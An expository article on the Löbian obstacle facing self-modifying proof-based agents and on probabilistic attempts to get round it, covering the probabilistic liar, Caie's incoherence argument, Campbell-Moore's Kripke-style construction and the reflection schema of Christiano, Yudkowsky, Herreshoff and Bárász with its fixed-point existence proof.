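# Probabilistic self-trust and the Löbian obstacle: reflective distributions, reflective oracles and logical inductors

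## The Löbian obstacle and the proposal to trust by probability

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. An agent that acts only on mathematical proof cannot prove that everything provable in its own proof system is true. It therefore has trouble justifying the construction of a successor that uses the same system, even an exact copy of itself. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper, a draft of which was announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They refined the work at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Also in 2013, they and two other researchers proposed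 using probability where proof fails, since an agent that cannot prove its successor is right might still be nearly certain that it is.

### Why approving a successor takes more than a proof

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is one example. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent that acts on the theorems of such a theory. The agent makes an observation o, for which it has a default action f(o), the fallback. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action a, together with a proof in T of the inequality

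EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it falls back on f(o). The fallback can be as timid as doing nothing. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however unreliable the suggester may be.

Now let the proposed action be the installation of a successor. The successor has the same design, with its own fallback f′ and its own theory T′. To approve it, the original agent (the parent) needs the inequality above for the action "install the successor". Three statements, each proved in T, would be enough:

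1. The expected utility of installing the successor is the average, over the observations o′ it might make, of the expected utility of what it then does. (Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the case in which the agent's ordinary input and output break down.)
2. If the successor always took its fallback action, the result would be at least as good as f(o).
3. For every observation o′, the successor's actual action is at least as good as its fallback f′(o′).

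Statements 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment. Statement 3 is about the successor's reasoning, and it is where the trouble lies. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that for every o′ the successor either takes its fallback or has found a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good. If it takes the fallback, there is nothing more to show. If it has found a proof, the parent knows that T′ proves "this action is at least as good", and it needs to know that the action is at least as good. Write □φ for "T′ proves φ". The missing step is then

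□φ → φ, for every sentence φ.

This is the soundness schema. It is a schema because it supplies a separate axiom for each sentence, stating that if the theory proves the sentence, then the sentence is true.

The parent needs such a schema because it cannot check the successor's proof line by line. The successor has not found the proof yet, and it may be better at finding proofs than the parent is. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls the general point the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do would itself be just as smart, so its trust in the successor must rest on abstract facts about it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched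 the game tree, and from that they could conclude that it was trying to win. In the formal work, the principle becomes a rule, stated in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, that the successor's inputs, internal states and outputs should appear only inside quantifiers. Statement 3 follows this rule because it begins "for every observation" and names no particular action.

The Vingean principle also explains MIRI's interest in proof-based agents. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proof. But it argues that expected-utility maximisation, as usually modelled, does not respect the principle, and that proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available in 2015.

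Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they approve building agents highly similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. More generally, a property tiles if an agent that has it does not prefer to change it in itself or its successors. For the property "acts on proofs in T" to tile, the parent must be able to approve a successor that also acts on proofs in T.

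### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list and which contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. With □φ now standing for "T proves φ", Löb's theorem reads:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" exactly when φ is already a theorem of T, in which case the assurance is unnecessary.

This rules out the soundness schema with T′ = T. A theory can contain the schema for itself, but by Löb's theorem it then proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. The instance of the schema for φ = "0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", so a theory that contained it would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind can do. Fallenstein and Soares note that T would prove every possible action at least as good as the successor's fallback,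 whatever that fallback was. The check on the suggester would therefore no longer exclude any action.

The alternative is to keep T as ZFC, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent. T then lacks the schema, so the argument for statement 3 fails and the agent cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Its designers could argue from outside that T is sound and the design is therefore safe, but the agent cannot make that argument about its own copy.

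Some repairs work within the proof-based setting, but none of those described here gives an agent full trust in an equal. The simplest weakens the successor's theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one in T₅, and so on until the sequence ends at T₀ after seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of sound theories that lets the rewriting continue forever. Each theory proves the next one sound, but only for sentences of a restricted form, such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t", where a computation can settle each case. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead allows the second agent to think but not to act.

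The problem arises for belief as well as proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three conditions on the operator □, together with sentences that can refer to themselves. If □ means "the agent believes", the conditions are that the agent believes whatever the logic derives, believes what follows from its beliefs by simple inference, and believes that it believes what it believes. The standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy satisfy all three. The logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema again. The usual logic of belief adds only that no agent believes a contradiction, but this single instance of the schema is enough to make the logic inconsistent once self-reference is available. To avoid the problem, a probabilistic system has to break one of the three conditions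 or accept something weaker than the schema.

### Probabilities on sentences

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made the proposal in 2013. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they had found a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. Their system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. It follows a rule called the reflection schema, which states that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, the system is certain that it does.

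Probability looked promising because Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent T from proving its own consistency but does not prevent a probability distribution from giving "T is consistent" a probability of 0.99, or even 1. A high probability for this sentence does not solve the problem, because an agent that acts on probabilities wants a successor that also acts on them. The agent therefore needs confidence in the probabilities themselves rather than in the soundness of T, for instance confidence that sentences with a probability above some threshold are true.

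What counts as a reasonable assignment of probabilities to sentences? Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three conditions. An assignment P, which gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1, is coherent if

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a sentence true by logic alone;
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are equivalent;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

In this report, a "coherent distribution" is a probability assignment in which the axioms of T, and therefore all its theorems, have probability 1.

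If the sentences A, B and "A and B" have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, then by the third condition "A and not B" has probability 0.3 and "B and not A" has 0.2. This leaves 0.2 for the case in which both are false, so the probabilities are consistent. If "A and B" had probability 0.05 instead, with A and B unchanged, "A and not B" would have 0.55 and "B and not A" would have 0.45. These three cases would add up to 1.05, leaving −0.05 for the case in which both are false. A bookmaker could profit from an agent that bets at these prices. He sells it a bet on A for 0.60 and a bet on B for 0.50, and buys from it a bet on "A and B" for 0.05, where each bet pays 1 if its sentence is true. After all three trades he has taken in a net 1.05, and his net payout is never more than 1.

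The first set of numbers can fail as well. Suppose that T proves "if A then B". Then "A and not B" must have probability 0, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B), and assigning 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B is incoherent. This holds however long the proof is, and even if nobody has found it. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which means already knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, coherent distributions correspond to probability distributions over the models of T, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. Every theorem of T is true in all of these models, so a coherent distribution must give it probability 1.

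Real reasoners fall far short of this. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has empirical uncertainty about the chute, which ordinary probability theory handles well. Someone who knows every lever of the machine but cannot work out what it will do has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. Yuan's example is the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, while a coherent distribution over the theorems of arithmetic gives one of them probability 1 and the rest 0.

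A parent that has read its successor's source code may still not know what the code will do. The uncertainty that the Vingean principle describes is therefore logical uncertainty, at least where it concerns the code's behavior. A coherent distribution would remove this uncertainty because it assumes that the agent has already done all the computing. In *Uniform Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) study how to assign probabilities to the results of computations that require too much computation to run. They note that some algorithms produce probabilities that become coherent in the limit, but this leaves open how good the probabilities are at any finite time. Logical inductors are the best-known attempt to address that question. They assign prices to sentences so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while taking only bounded risk.

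### Deferring to one's later self

Philosophers had a principle of probabilistic self-trust well before this work began. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in the paper "Belief and the Will" and called it Reflection. Let P₀(A) be an agent's present credence in A, and P₁(A) its credence at some later time. The principle requires

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

An agent's credence in A, conditional on its later having credence r in A, should be r. It follows, as Briggs puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, that present credence should equal expected future credence. If an agent thinks its credence in A tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, its credence today should be 0.6.

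Reflection is roughly the counterpart for credences of the soundness schema for proofs. The schema takes an agent from "the successor proves φ" to φ, and Reflection takes it from "my later credence in φ is r" to a present credence of r. Reflection has well-known counterexamples. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to his critics, says that most of their cases resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would derange his judgement and had good reason not to defer to it. This objection is important for a self-modifying agent because deference makes sense only towards a later self that reasons well, and whether the successor reasons well is what the parent set out to establish. Reflection is therefore more useful here as a property to prove of a particular kind of reasoner than as a rule for all reasoners.

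Carrying the principle over to mathematics raises a further difficulty. Spohn (2023) states his version only for empirical propositions and regards the epistemology of the formal sciences as a very different topic. Arithmetic sentences can encode claims about computations, so if a computation produces the agent's credences, some of the sentences the agent must assign credences to will be about those credences.

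Any attempt to replace proof with probability therefore raises three questions: whether the system can describe its own beliefs without contradicting itself, whether it trusts its later beliefs (in the sense of Reflection or something close to it), and whether it trusts its later actions. Trust in later beliefs does not guarantee trust in later actions, since an agent could defer to its later self on every question of fact and still have no assurance that this later self will choose well. An agent can also trust too much. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* points out that the strongest remedies for the obstacle lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead an agent to put off a task forever because at every moment it trusts its successors to do it.

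## Why a reasoner cannot know its own probabilities exactly

A coherent distribution runs into trouble when its language can describe the distribution itself. Suppose the language contains arithmetic and a symbol P for the system's own probabilities. Arithmetic can code sentences as numbers. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, then supplies, for any property the language can express, a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. For the property "has a probability below 0.5", the result is a sentence G with

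G ↔ P(G) < 0.5.

G is the probabilistic liar. The equivalence is a theorem, so a coherent distribution must give both sides the same probability.

Now suppose that the system knows its own probabilities exactly. Whenever P(φ) = r, the sentence "P(φ) = r" has probability 1. Philosophers call this introspection. It leaves no possible value for P(G):

- If P(G) is below 0.5, say 0.3, the system is certain that P(G) = 0.3 and therefore certain that P(G) < 0.5. But that is G, so P(G) must be 1.
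- If P(G) is 0.5 or more, say 0.8, the system is certain that P(G) = 0.8 and therefore certain that G is false. So P(G) must be 0.

The value 0.5 looks like a natural compromise, but it falls under the second case and fails like the rest.

The contradiction requires much less than exact knowledge. Michael Caie's "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) assumes only that the thinker is more than 50% confident about which side of 0.5 her credence is on. If her credence in G is at least 0.5, she is more than 50% confident that it is, and so more than 50% confident that G is false. Coherence then requires her credence in G to be below 0.5. If it is below 0.5, the same reasoning requires it to be above. Schechter's "A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles" (2024) restates Caie's assumption and points out that it is still demanding, because the thinker must tell credences just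 above 0.5 from credences just below it without error.

Sentences like G can also arise outside arithmetic. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence. Alice cannot hide her confidence, so she gets the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Egan and Elga argued that a rational agent in this position should refuse to believe the equivalence between the promotion and her low credence. Alice could refuse because her boss's policy is an empirical matter, but a coherent reasoner must accept the corresponding equivalence for G, since it follows from arithmetic.

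### Truth and probability

The ordinary liar is a sentence that is true exactly if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* analyses it in the same way, but with two cases instead of the continuum of cases for G. Tarski's theorem generalises the result to show that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can contain a predicate T for which it proves "T(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ of its own language. The argument about G uses introspection where the liar argument uses these biconditionals.

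One paradox about truth does not carry over directly to probability. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) starts from a version of the liar paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The paradox derives a contradiction from two principles: if a sentence is true, then what it says is the case, and if a sentence has a proof, then it is true. If "true" is replaced with "has probability 1", the second principle remains plausible, since theorems should have probability 1, but the first does not, since a sentence can have probability 1 and still be false. Without the first principle, a consistent theory is possible, and the paper gives one. It combines the usual laws of finite probability with a rule that assigns probability 1 to whatever the theory proves, including theorems about probability.

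The theory allows very little self-knowledge. It becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that P(P(φ) = 1) = 1 whenever P(φ) = 1. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1". If P(λ) were 1, then by the axiom "P(λ) = 1" would also have probability 1. This is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. The theory therefore proves that P(λ) is not 1, and so proves λ. But then P(λ) must be 1, which is a contradiction.

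This axiom covers only certainties, so it is weaker than full introspection, and a distribution may in fact satisfy it. The contradiction appears when the theory includes it as an axiom and so assigns it probability 1. The converse axiom, that P(P(φ) = 1) = 1 implies P(φ) = 1, causes no contradiction.

Another of their results, which comes close to the Löbian obstacle, is that no consistent theory S extending theirs can prove, for every sentence φ, that if S proves φ then P(φ) = 1. This is much weaker than the soundness schema, since it requires theorems only to have probability 1, not to be true. It should even be correct for a reasonable S. But a diagonal sentence turns a proof of it in S into a proof in S that S is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. Replacing "true" with "certain" in the parent's assurance about its successor is therefore not enough to make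 the assurance provable.

### What each escape gives up

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep G out of the language, either with a hierarchy in which each level can refer to the probabilities only of sentences at lower levels, or with a probability operator that attaches to sentences as "not" does. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that such languages cannot easily express general claims such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief". A language that treats probability as a predicate of sentences can express this claim, but if it also includes arithmetic, it contains G.

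If G stays, something else must go:

- **Exact self-knowledge.** The 2013 proposal by Christiano and his co-authors keeps coherence and lets the system know its probabilities only to within open intervals. Reflective oracles answer questions at the exact threshold at random.
- **Determinate values.** G may have a range of probabilities, or none. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement on it.
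- **Classical logic.** The case analysis assumes that P(G) either is below 0.5 or is not. Dropping this assumption is not enough, because proof by contradiction would still turn the failure of the first case into a proof of the second, which fails too. The logic must restrict proof by contradiction as well, as some three-valued logics do.
- **Coherence.** The agent keeps its self-knowledge and breaks the laws of probability.

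### Caie's case for incoherent credences

Caie argued that the last of these escapes can be rational, although it looks like a plain error. He objected to a standard defence of coherence, the argument from accuracy. According to this argument, an agent's credences should be as close to the truth as possible, and for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth in every possible world. As Campbell-Moore reports it, Caie's objection is that the agent's credence in G helps to determine which world is actual, so she should care only about how accurate her credences would be in a world that could be actual if she held them.

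An agent's inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared distances between her credences and the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If her credences are coherent, with x in G and 1 − x in "not G", her inaccuracy is lowest at x = 0.5. G is then false, because 0.5 is not below 0.5, and her inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she instead has credence 0.5 in G and 1 in "not G", G is still false, but her inaccuracy is only 0.25. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5, but they are more accurate than any coherent pair. She is also rightly certain of a fact about herself, since "not G" is equivalent to the claim that her credence in G is at least 0.5.

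Campbell-Moore replied in the *Philosophical Review* in 2015. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argued that Caie's own criterion leads to the same failure of introspection, so coherence is not to blame. The criterion also gives different results depending on how inaccuracy is measured, and it conflicts with betting arguments. In her thesis, she adds that it can require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. Giving up coherence therefore does not reliably provide the self-knowledge that was supposed to justify giving it up. She proposes that an agent should use its current credences to judge any others it considers adopting.

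The betting argument also fails for G. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if G is true, at a price equal to her credence x in G. If x is at least 0.5, G is false, and a bookmaker who sells her the bet gains x. If x is below 0.5, G is true, and a bookmaker who buys the bet from her gains 1 − x. She loses whatever her credence is, coherent or not. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not bet with her credences in such a case. This is a reasonable defence of the credences, but it offers little to someone designing an agent that maximises expected utility, because such an agent bets with its credences whenever it acts.

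### Building up probabilities in stages

Campbell-Moore's alternative gives up determinate values. It extends a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975, in which a procedure assigns truth values to sentences in stages and never assigns one to the liar. To handle probability, she uses a set of possible worlds, each with a measure representing the weight an agent in that world gives to every world.

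Campbell-Moore illustrates this with an urn containing 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. If the ball is not yellow, the agent gives the blue and red worlds weight 1/2 each. The procedure starts with no accepted sentences and first settles those that mention neither truth nor probability, so it accepts "the ball is blue" at the blue world and rejects it at the other two. In the next stage it accepts "the probability of blue is 1/2" at the blue and red worlds, and in the stage after that it accepts "it is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2". It accepts or rejects "φ is true" one stage after it does the same for φ.

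The rule for probability has to allow for sentences that are still open. At a given world, the procedure accepts "P(φ) ≥ a" if the worlds where it has accepted φ have a total weight of at least a. It rejects "P(φ) ≥ a" if the worlds where it has rejected φ have a total weight of more than 1 − a, since the probability of φ can no longer reach a. Suppose three worlds have weight 1/3 each, and the procedure has accepted φ at one, rejected it at another and left it open at the third. It accepts "P(φ) ≥ 0.3", rejects "P(φ) ≥ 0.7" and leaves "P(φ) ≥ 0.5" open. The probability of φ is then a range from 1/3 to 2/3.

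Later stages add verdicts and never withdraw them. If the stages continue long enough, through infinitely many if necessary, they reach a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. Ordinary sentences such as those about the urn have a single probability there, but G does not. The procedure can accept G at some world only after rejecting it at worlds with more than half the weight, and can reject G only after accepting it at worlds with at least half. It starts with no verdicts, so it can never do either, and the probability of G remains the whole range from 0 to 1. The procedure accepts an "or" sentence only after accepting one of its parts, so "G or not G" has the same range, and some of the ordinary laws of probability therefore fail.

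Introspection needs care in this setting. As a last step, Campbell-Moore turns the fixed point into an ordinary two-valued model by treating every truth or probability claim that the procedure never accepted as false. "It is not the case that P(G) ≥ 0.5" then holds merely because the procedure never reached a verdict. Introspection in its plain form would make the agent certain of this claim, and she is not. Campbell-Moore therefore states the principle with the truth predicate T:

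if T("P(φ) ≥ a"), then P("P(φ) ≥ a") = 1,

and likewise for "not P(φ) ≥ a". T applies only to what the procedure has accepted, so the principle requires nothing about G. It holds at fixed points whenever each world's measure gives weight 1 to worlds with that same measure. The idea comes from Johannes Stern, who held that moving between a sentence and its name is the job of the truth predicate and that other predicates should leave it alone. The agent then knows every probability that the procedure has settled, but a range from 0 to 1 gives her no guidance on how to act where G matters.

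Hannes Leitgeb's type-free theory of 2012 uses a different theory of truth, the revision theory, which starts from a guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly. The liar sentence alternates between true and false, and a sentence's probability can be how often it is true across the revisions. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) extends the idea to revision sequences that continue past every finite stage. This approach keeps classical logic and ordinary probability, but it is hard to single out one stage as correct.

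Leitgeb's theory also has a problem with infinity. At its last stage, it gives probability 1 to the claim that some number has a certain property, but for every n it gives probability 0 to the claim that any of the numbers 0 to n has it. Campbell-Moore's construction avoids this if the measures on worlds are countably additive, meaning that the usual addition rule extends to infinite sums. Cieśliński and colleagues found that adding a similar rule to their own theory leaves it consistent but not omega-consistent. The theory then proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves of each particular number that it doesn't. They consider that almost as bad as inconsistency.

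### A paradox for deference

Van Fraassen's Reflection principle concerns later credences. Its counterpart for a single moment is

P(φ | P(φ) = r) = r,

wherever the condition has positive probability. Van Fraassen thought this part of his view uncontroversial. Cieśliński and colleagues show that their theory becomes inconsistent if it adopts the principle as an axiom. They add that the trouble spreads to Reflection over time. An agent who learns nothing between today and tomorrow may have the same credences on both days, and deferring to tomorrow's credences is then deferring to today's.

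One reply is that the principle was too strong to begin with. In Schechter's version the credence is the ideally rational one, written Cr, and David Christensen, Adam Elga and Timothy Williamson had all rejected the principle in that form. Elga's reason was that learning what one's rational credence was before the news is itself news, and may justify a different credence. Schechter answers by keeping only the case r = 0, where this objection fails because updating on evidence cannot raise a credence of 0. In ordinary probability theory that case is equivalent to

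Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

It would be odd, in other words, to give any credence to "A, and the rational credence in A is zero".

Even this leads to a contradiction. Let L be equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0". By the principle, "L and Cr(L) = 0" has credence 0. That sentence is equivalent to "L and L", and therefore to L, so Cr(L) = 0. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, but a sentence with a proof should not have credence 0. The derivation does not use the law of excluded middle or proof by contradiction, so many of the logics designed for the ordinary liar paradox do not block it by themselves.

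Schechter lists five responses:

- reject the principle,
- accept the contradiction,
- deny that L has a rational credence,
- split credence into a hierarchy of levels,
- deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L.

Accepting the contradiction does not help with a variant that derives credence 1 in any sentence. Denying that L has a rational credence fits theories like Kripke's, but it leaves some meaningful sentences without credences. Schechter allows that rejecting the principle may be the best option, but this means giving up more than rejecting the full version does. The zero case also follows from Kevin Dorst's weaker principle of trust and, if there are only countably many candidates for the rational credence function, from Elga's own replacement for the full version, so someone who rejects the zero case has to give those up too.

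## A probability distribution that almost contains its own truth predicate

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász kept the system's probabilities coherent by giving up the requirement that it know them exactly. Their paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), proves that a coherent system can still know each of its probabilities to any finite number of decimal places. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four proved that one version after another could not work. A promising version appeared a day after the workshop was due to end.

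Theories like Kripke's already avoid Tarski's theorem by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. The draft excerpt that MIRI published calls this somewhat unsatisfying. Such a language has no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined, nothing limits how many sentences are undefined, and many properties that matter for self-reference are undefined. Probabilities keep more information because sentences that would all be labelled "undefined" can get different values, such as 0.9 and 0.1.

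### The reflection schema

The construction starts from a language L and a consistent theory T in that language, such as ZFC. Adding a new symbol P gives a larger language, L′. The outer probability of a sentence φ, written ℙ(φ), is the number the distribution assigns to φ. The inner probability, P(φ), is an expression of L′. "P(φ) < 0.5" is therefore a sentence, and it has an outer probability of its own. (Strictly speaking, P applies to the number that codes φ.)

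Coherence alone does not connect ℙ to the symbol P. In his *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, Nate Soares gives the example of a coherent distribution with ℙ(φ) = 1 that assigns probability 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1". No coherent distribution can meet the obvious requirement for ruling this out, which is that for all rational numbers a and b, a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) < 1". Then ℙ(H) < 1 if and only if "P(H) < 1" has probability 1, and so if and only if ℙ(H) = 1, which is a contradiction.

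The reflection schema keeps one direction. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If ℙ(φ) = 0.7, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.7, but it need not be certain that P(φ) = 0.7. The schema also covers probabilities of 0 and 1, because a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if ℙ(φ) = 1, the system is certain that P(φ) is greater than 0.999, because 1 lies strictly between 0.999 and 2.

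A converse follows:

if ℙ(a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

The converse holds because, if ℙ(φ) were below a, the schema would make the system certain that P(φ) < a, so "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" would have probability 0. The same reasoning applies if ℙ(φ) is above b. The converse is surprisingly strong, because the system's claim about itself must be correct if the system gives it any positive probability, however small. Abram Demski, who discussed the draft with Christiano in the comments on the announcement, found this the strangest part of the result.

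The strict inequalities are essential. With "≤" in place of "<", the schema would apply with a = b, and the system would assign probability 1 to the exact value of each of its rational probabilities. The probabilistic liar would then have no possible value. One reader suggested trying closed intervals anyway, and was told that the authors had tried them "a fair bit" without success.

### Why such a distribution exists

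The proof treats a whole distribution as a single point. Each sentence of L′ supplies one coordinate, with a value between 0 and 1, so the points form a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Let A be the set of points that are coherent distributions and give every theorem of T probability 1. Four facts about A are needed:

- It is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model, and assigning 1 to the sentences true in that model and 0 to the others gives a coherent distribution.
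- It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in A is also in A.
- It is closed, meaning that a limit of distributions in A is in A. Each condition for coherence is an equation between a few coordinates, and such equations survive limits.
- It is compact, since it is a closed part of the cube, and the cube is compact by a theorem of Andrey Tychonoff.

Next, for each distribution ℙ in A, collect the sentences "a < P(φ) < b" for which ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Together they describe ℙ correctly. Let f(ℙ) be the set of distributions ℚ in A that assign probability 1 to every sentence in this description. A distribution ℙ satisfies the reflection schema exactly when it belongs to f(ℙ), so the task is to find such a ℙ.

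The proof uses separate distributions ℙ and ℚ because the distributions that satisfy the schema do not form a convex set. Suppose one of them assigns 0.2 to some sentence and another assigns 0.8, and each gives probability 1 to the inner value being within 0.01 of the value it assigns. Their equal mixture assigns 0.5, but it gives probability one half to an inner value near 0.2 and one half to one near 0.8, so its description of itself is wrong. But for a fixed ℙ, f(ℙ) is convex, because if two distributions both give the description of ℙ probability 1, so does any mixture of them.

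f(ℙ) is also non-empty. Choose a model of T and interpret the symbol P in it as the function ℙ. The description of ℙ is then true in the model, and the distribution that assigns 1 to everything true there belongs to f(ℙ). This step relies on T having no axioms about P that the interpretation might violate. Benya Fallenstein pointed out that the restriction is awkward for ZFC, which has an axiom for each condition that can pick out a subset of a given set. One would like those conditions to mention P, so as to form, say, the set of all sentences in a given collection with a probability above one half. Fallenstein suggested requiring instead that T be consistent with the description of any coherent distribution, and argued that ZFC with the enlarged axioms satisfies this. Christiano agreed that the change looked workable.

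The probabilistic liar G, equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", illustrates what f does:

- If ℙ(G) is below 0.5, every ℚ in f(ℙ) has ℚ(G) = 1.
- If ℙ(G) is above 0.5, every ℚ in f(ℙ) has ℚ(G) = 0.
- If ℙ(G) is exactly 0.5, ℚ(G) can be anything from 0 to 1.

Repeatedly correcting a distribution would therefore never settle. A value of 0.3 for G leads to 1, then to 0, then to 1 again. But the graph of f steps down from 1 to 0 along a vertical segment at 0.5, and this segment crosses the diagonal, where input equals output, at height 0.5. The segment is there because, at exactly 0.5, the description of ℙ only places P(G) inside intervals around 0.5, which does not determine whether G is true. With an exact description, the graph would have no vertical segment and would jump over the diagonal.

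The general proof needs f to have a closed graph, so that no such gaps occur. Suppose ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converge to ℙ, ℚ₁, ℚ₂, … converge to ℚ, and each ℚₙ is in f(ℙₙ). We must show that ℚ is in f(ℙ). Take any sentence "a < P(φ) < b" in the description of ℙ. Since ℙ(φ) lies strictly inside the interval, so does ℙₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, ℚₙ gives the sentence probability 1, so the limit ℚ does too. With closed intervals this argument fails, because ℙ(φ) could lie on the boundary while every ℙₙ(φ) lies just outside.

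The last step uses the infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg proved. If a map with a closed graph sends each point of a non-empty, compact and convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set, then some point belongs to its own image. For f, such a point is a distribution ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ), so ℙ gives probability 1 to its own description.

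### Infinitesimal inner values

The usual liar argument still rules out every outer probability above or below 0.5, so ℙ(G) = 0.5 exactly. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", the system also assigns probability 0.5 to the inner value P(G) being below 0.5. But under the schema it assigns probability 1 to P(G) being greater than 0.49, greater than 0.499, and so on. It therefore assigns probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5 by less than any ordinary positive number.

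Models of T can contain such values. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Non-standard models satisfy the same axioms but also contain numbers larger than all of these. If N is one of the larger numbers, 1/N is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n, so it is an infinitesimal. A coherent distribution is a distribution over models. In half of the models, by weight, P(G) is infinitesimally below 0.5, and in the other half it is 0.5 or infinitesimally above.

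Yudkowsky's example in the announcement uses a threshold of 30%. He describes the system as assigning the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below the threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. In general, a liar sentence with threshold p has outer probability p, so a proportion p of the probability must lie just below p.

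One commenter suggested a way to make sense of the infinitesimals. If an agent computes an endless series of approximations to the distribution, and P stands for the whole series, then "P(G) is infinitesimally below 0.5" would mean that the approximations approach 0.5 from below. The commenter called the idea handwavy and did not claim that it led anywhere.

The infinitesimals come at the cost of omega-consistency. For each ordinary number n, the sentence

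P(G) < 0.5 − 1/n

has probability 0. Now consider the sentence "there is a number n such that P(G) < 0.5 − 1/n". Any value below 0.5 is below it by more than some 1/n, and T proves this, so the sentence is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5" and has probability 0.5. The system rejects the claim for every particular number and gives even odds to the claim that it holds for some number. In the models that make the general claim true, the n in question is one of the non-standard numbers.

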